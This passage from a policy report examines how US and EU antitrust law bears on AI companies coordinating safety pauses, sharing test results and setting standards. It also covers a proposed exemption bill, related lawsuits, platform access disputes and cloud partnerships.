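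EU law leaves more room for this argument. Under Article 101(3), an agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a benefit to society as a whole can count as a benefit to consumers if the people who benefit are largely the same as the consumers affected by the agreement. Avoiding a pandemic would benefit almost everyone, including those consumers. But if every leading laboratory paused, the companies would struggle to show that substantial competition remained.

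In the EU, an agreement can be a cartel even if it doesn't mention prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI companies could argue that a joint pause in development would do more for public health, whereas the carmakers had agreed to do less. The Commission's guidelines do not discuss AI safety agreements, so its response is uncertain.

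The penalties are large enough to deter a cautious company. Suppose the invented developer and its rivals agreed to a three-month pause, and a court found that the pause had cost their American customers $300 million. Tripled damages would be $900 million, or 45 percent of the developer's annual revenue. The developer could have to pay all of it, with no right under federal law to make the others contribute. The maximum EU fine, 10 percent of worldwide turnover, would be $200 million.

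### Sharing test results and setting standards

Rivals can do other safety work together with less antitrust risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and participants can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect an agreement to pause development.

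The Justice Department has argued that companies can violate Section 1 by sharing information with competitors, even if they don't agree to fix prices and even if the data are aggregated, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The hypothetical developer could fairly safely tell its rivals that a certain prompt made its model explain how to produce a nerve agent, and which filter blocks the prompt. It should not tell them its launch date, its prices or how good its next model is, because they could use that information to compete less hard.

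Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation antitrust law prevents. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. ProMarket warns that even a security alliance of AI companies risks violating Section 1. Companies seem to follow the stricter view. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, testified that its members "have not had a conversation" about how to counter distillation by foreign laboratories, because of antitrust concerns. But antitrust law can also be an excuse for a company that does not want to help its rivals. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which reports the testimony, concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation.

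A standards body can reduce the antitrust risk of cooperation if anyone may join and companies are free to ignore or exceed the standard. But companies can use safety standards against competitors. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an employee of a boiler-parts manufacturer used a position on a standards committee to help label a rival's device unsafe. The Supreme Court held the engineering society liable. A common standard for AI releases would be easier to defend if it specified which tests to run and what to publish than if it required companies to hold back a model.

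| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses by its own decision | Very low | It has agreed nothing with its rivals |
| Rivals jointly ask Congress to require a pause | Very low | American courts protect joint petitions to government |
| Rivals share jailbreaks and ways to block them | Low | The information says little about commercial plans |
| Rivals adopt an open, voluntary testing standard | Low to moderate | Companies can depart from it, but members might rig it |
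| Rivals share test results for unreleased models | Moderate | The results can reveal future products |
| An auditor triggers pauses under separate contracts | High | One company's test result limits another's output |
| Rivals promise each other to delay training or release | Highest | A court may treat the promise as illegal per se |

### Government requests, guidance and exemptions

A government request to a single company creates no agreement between competitors. OpenAI therefore took little antitrust risk when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. The risk would be much greater if officials asked five laboratories to wait and the laboratories then negotiated the length of the delay among themselves. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defense that officials had known about and approved their joint buying program.

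A statute that required every developer to stop at a certain danger level would remove most of the antitrust problem, as Felstead points out, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A narrower option is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense to antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used one for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the government might be able to do the same for AI without new legislation.

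Official guidance on collaboration between competitors is scarce. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, requested safe harbors covering AI safety and cybersecurity, and the Mercatus Center requested similar treatment of safety testing. State attorneys general opposed exceptions for particular industries, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. By August 2026 the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security.

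A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The department often takes months to answer. Neither a letter nor general guidance stops customers or states from suing, so a careful lawyer might still advise against a joint pause.

Congress could give companies stronger protection by passing the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which four members, two from each party, introduced on July 23, 2026. The bill would let companies share information and coordinate delays to address listed risks, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. A company that was sued would have to prove that it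 had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal, according to a summary of the bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026).

In Just Security, people who helped develop the proposal argue that the bill follows a precedent. In 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress protected such sharing by statute. The precedent supports the bill's provisions on sharing information better than those on delays, because warning a rival about a hacker does not keep any product off the market.

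FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

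These criticisms apply less to the July bill than to a broad exemption, because the bill puts the burden of proof on the companies. But that burden could make the bill less useful. If one executive wrote in an email that a delay would help the company catch up, a plaintiff could argue that safety was not the delay's only purpose. The bill also would not change EU law, so a joint delay that affected European customers could still violate Article 101.

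### The lawsuit over a slowdown

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a California federal court on September 18, 2026, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It contains no internal documents and does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

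The plaintiffs treat an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei as the offer. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to the complaint, the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk.

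The case faces at least two obstacles. First, under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar public statements may show only that several executives held the same opinion. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. Second, the plaintiffs must show that subscribers lost something. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a week before the suit and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so any slowdown in the improvement of its products is hard to see. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 would help the plaintiffs only if they could show the companies had coordinated them.

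### Reaching users through Google, WhatsApp and Apple

Even a good chatbot needs a way to reach people, and a few companies control phones, search engines and messaging apps. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the government's 2020 complaint did not mention AI, but the 2024 ruling included a section on it. By the time Mehta chose remedies in 2025, AI had become central to the case.

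Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini chatbot app, search engine, Chrome browser or Google Assistant. Google also may not require phone makers to install Gemini to get other Google apps. Its default deals can last only one year. It must share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. However, Mehta let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for placement, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search. The hypothetical developer could therefore compete for a place on a phone every year, but Google could still outbid it.

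Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google says it won by competing on the merits and wants the whole verdict overturned. The two sides jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Meanwhile, they are disputing in the trial court how to carry out the remedies.

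The European Commission has acted against Meta before finishing its investigation. Meta had banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, then offered to let them back for a fee. On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered it to restore free access (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal and complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free.

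The Commission published its full reasoning in October. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Temporary orders suit a market that changes this fast, but Meta may end up supplying its rivals for years because of a decision that turns out to be wrong.

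The third dispute began in August 2025, when Elon Musk's X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its devices. The plaintiffs said the arrangement shut out competing chatbots, including their own Grok. They dropped their claims against Apple on September 14, 2026, without disclosing terms, while the case against OpenAI continued, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026). A judge later refused to let OpenAI see the settlement, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. No court has yet decided whether the ChatGPT deal was illegal.

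### Partnerships between cloud companies and laboratories

Frontier laboratories need more computing power than most can afford, so several have taken money from the companies that sell it to them. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained large equity stakes, rights to share revenue, and some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to limit the laboratories' dealings with others. The laboratories had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

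The report warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and skilled engineers, and make it costly for a laboratory to change its cloud provider. They could also give the cloud company confidential information about a laboratory that competes with its own AI products. But the staff did not measure actual harm or conclude that anyone had broken the law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same partnerships as possible mergers, and none of them reached a full investigation.

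| Partnership | UK decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: not a reviewable merger | Anthropic's UK revenue and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: not a reviewable merger | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: not a reviewable merger | Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control |

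The reviews ended early because merger law covers changes in who controls a company, and the cloud companies had bought minority stakes and signed supply contracts instead of buying the laboratories. Anthropic also had little UK revenue at the time. The decisions are therefore little evidence of whether the partnerships harm competition. The UK authority did treat Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI company, as a merger. It examined the effects and cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor.

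Since January 2025, the UK has had an additional test for deciding which deals it can review. It covers a buyer with at least a third of a market and substantial UK revenue, even if the other company earns little. This test would make a deal like Amazon's easier to review, though the authority would still have to show material influence. If the invented developer takes money from a cloud company, it should keep the right to buy computing power elsewhere and restrict who at the investor can see its research. Both steps would reduce the investor's influence and the risk that regulators object.

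### Whether more competition makes AI safer

Competition can encourage laboratories to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. Adding teams could make a disaster more likely. So could letting the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may take more risks to catch up. If that is right, sharing test results for unreleased models could be dangerous as well as legally risky, while sharing safeguards would not have the same effect.

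Evidence from other industries partly supports the concern. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analyzed millions of vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more local competitors were more lenient. Drivers wanted to pass the test, while other people breathed the pollution. AI customers likewise want capable models, and much of the risk of a catastrophe falls on outsiders. But garages are a poor comparison for AI laboratories, which could lose their reputations, or much more, in a single accident.

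Most direct evidence from AI companies comes from insiders' statements. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". The employees who signed the July 2026 letter made a similar complaint. These people know their workplaces, but their statements aren't enough to establish how much safer the companies would have been with fewer rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026 while competing fiercely, so competition does not always rule out caution.

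Having few developers creates other dangers. Anthropic alone chose which organizations would get Mythos Preview first, and the White House explained its unpublished testing framework to a small group of companies. With fewer developers, each would have more control over such decisions and more influence over officials. In the Pentagon dispute, competition from OpenAI kept one company from dictating terms to the government, but it also made the limits Anthropic set less effective.

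The industry's future concentration is uncertain. Felstead cites RAND research that found signs of a natural monopoly in foundation models, meaning that one company could serve the market more cheaply than several. Others dispute the concern about concentration. Chinese open-weight models that trail the leaders by only a few months also make a lasting monopoly less likely, but they add competitors that an American agreement would not bind.

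The choice is therefore partly about who should decide how fast AI development proceeds. Under an antitrust exemption, the leading companies would decide when to stop, when to restart and whom to include, and could act on those decisions before the public knew about them. A statute could apply the same safety limit to every developer selling in the country and let them compete on everything else. Legislators would take longer to agree on that limit than a few executives, but small rivals and the public would have a chance to object before it took effect.
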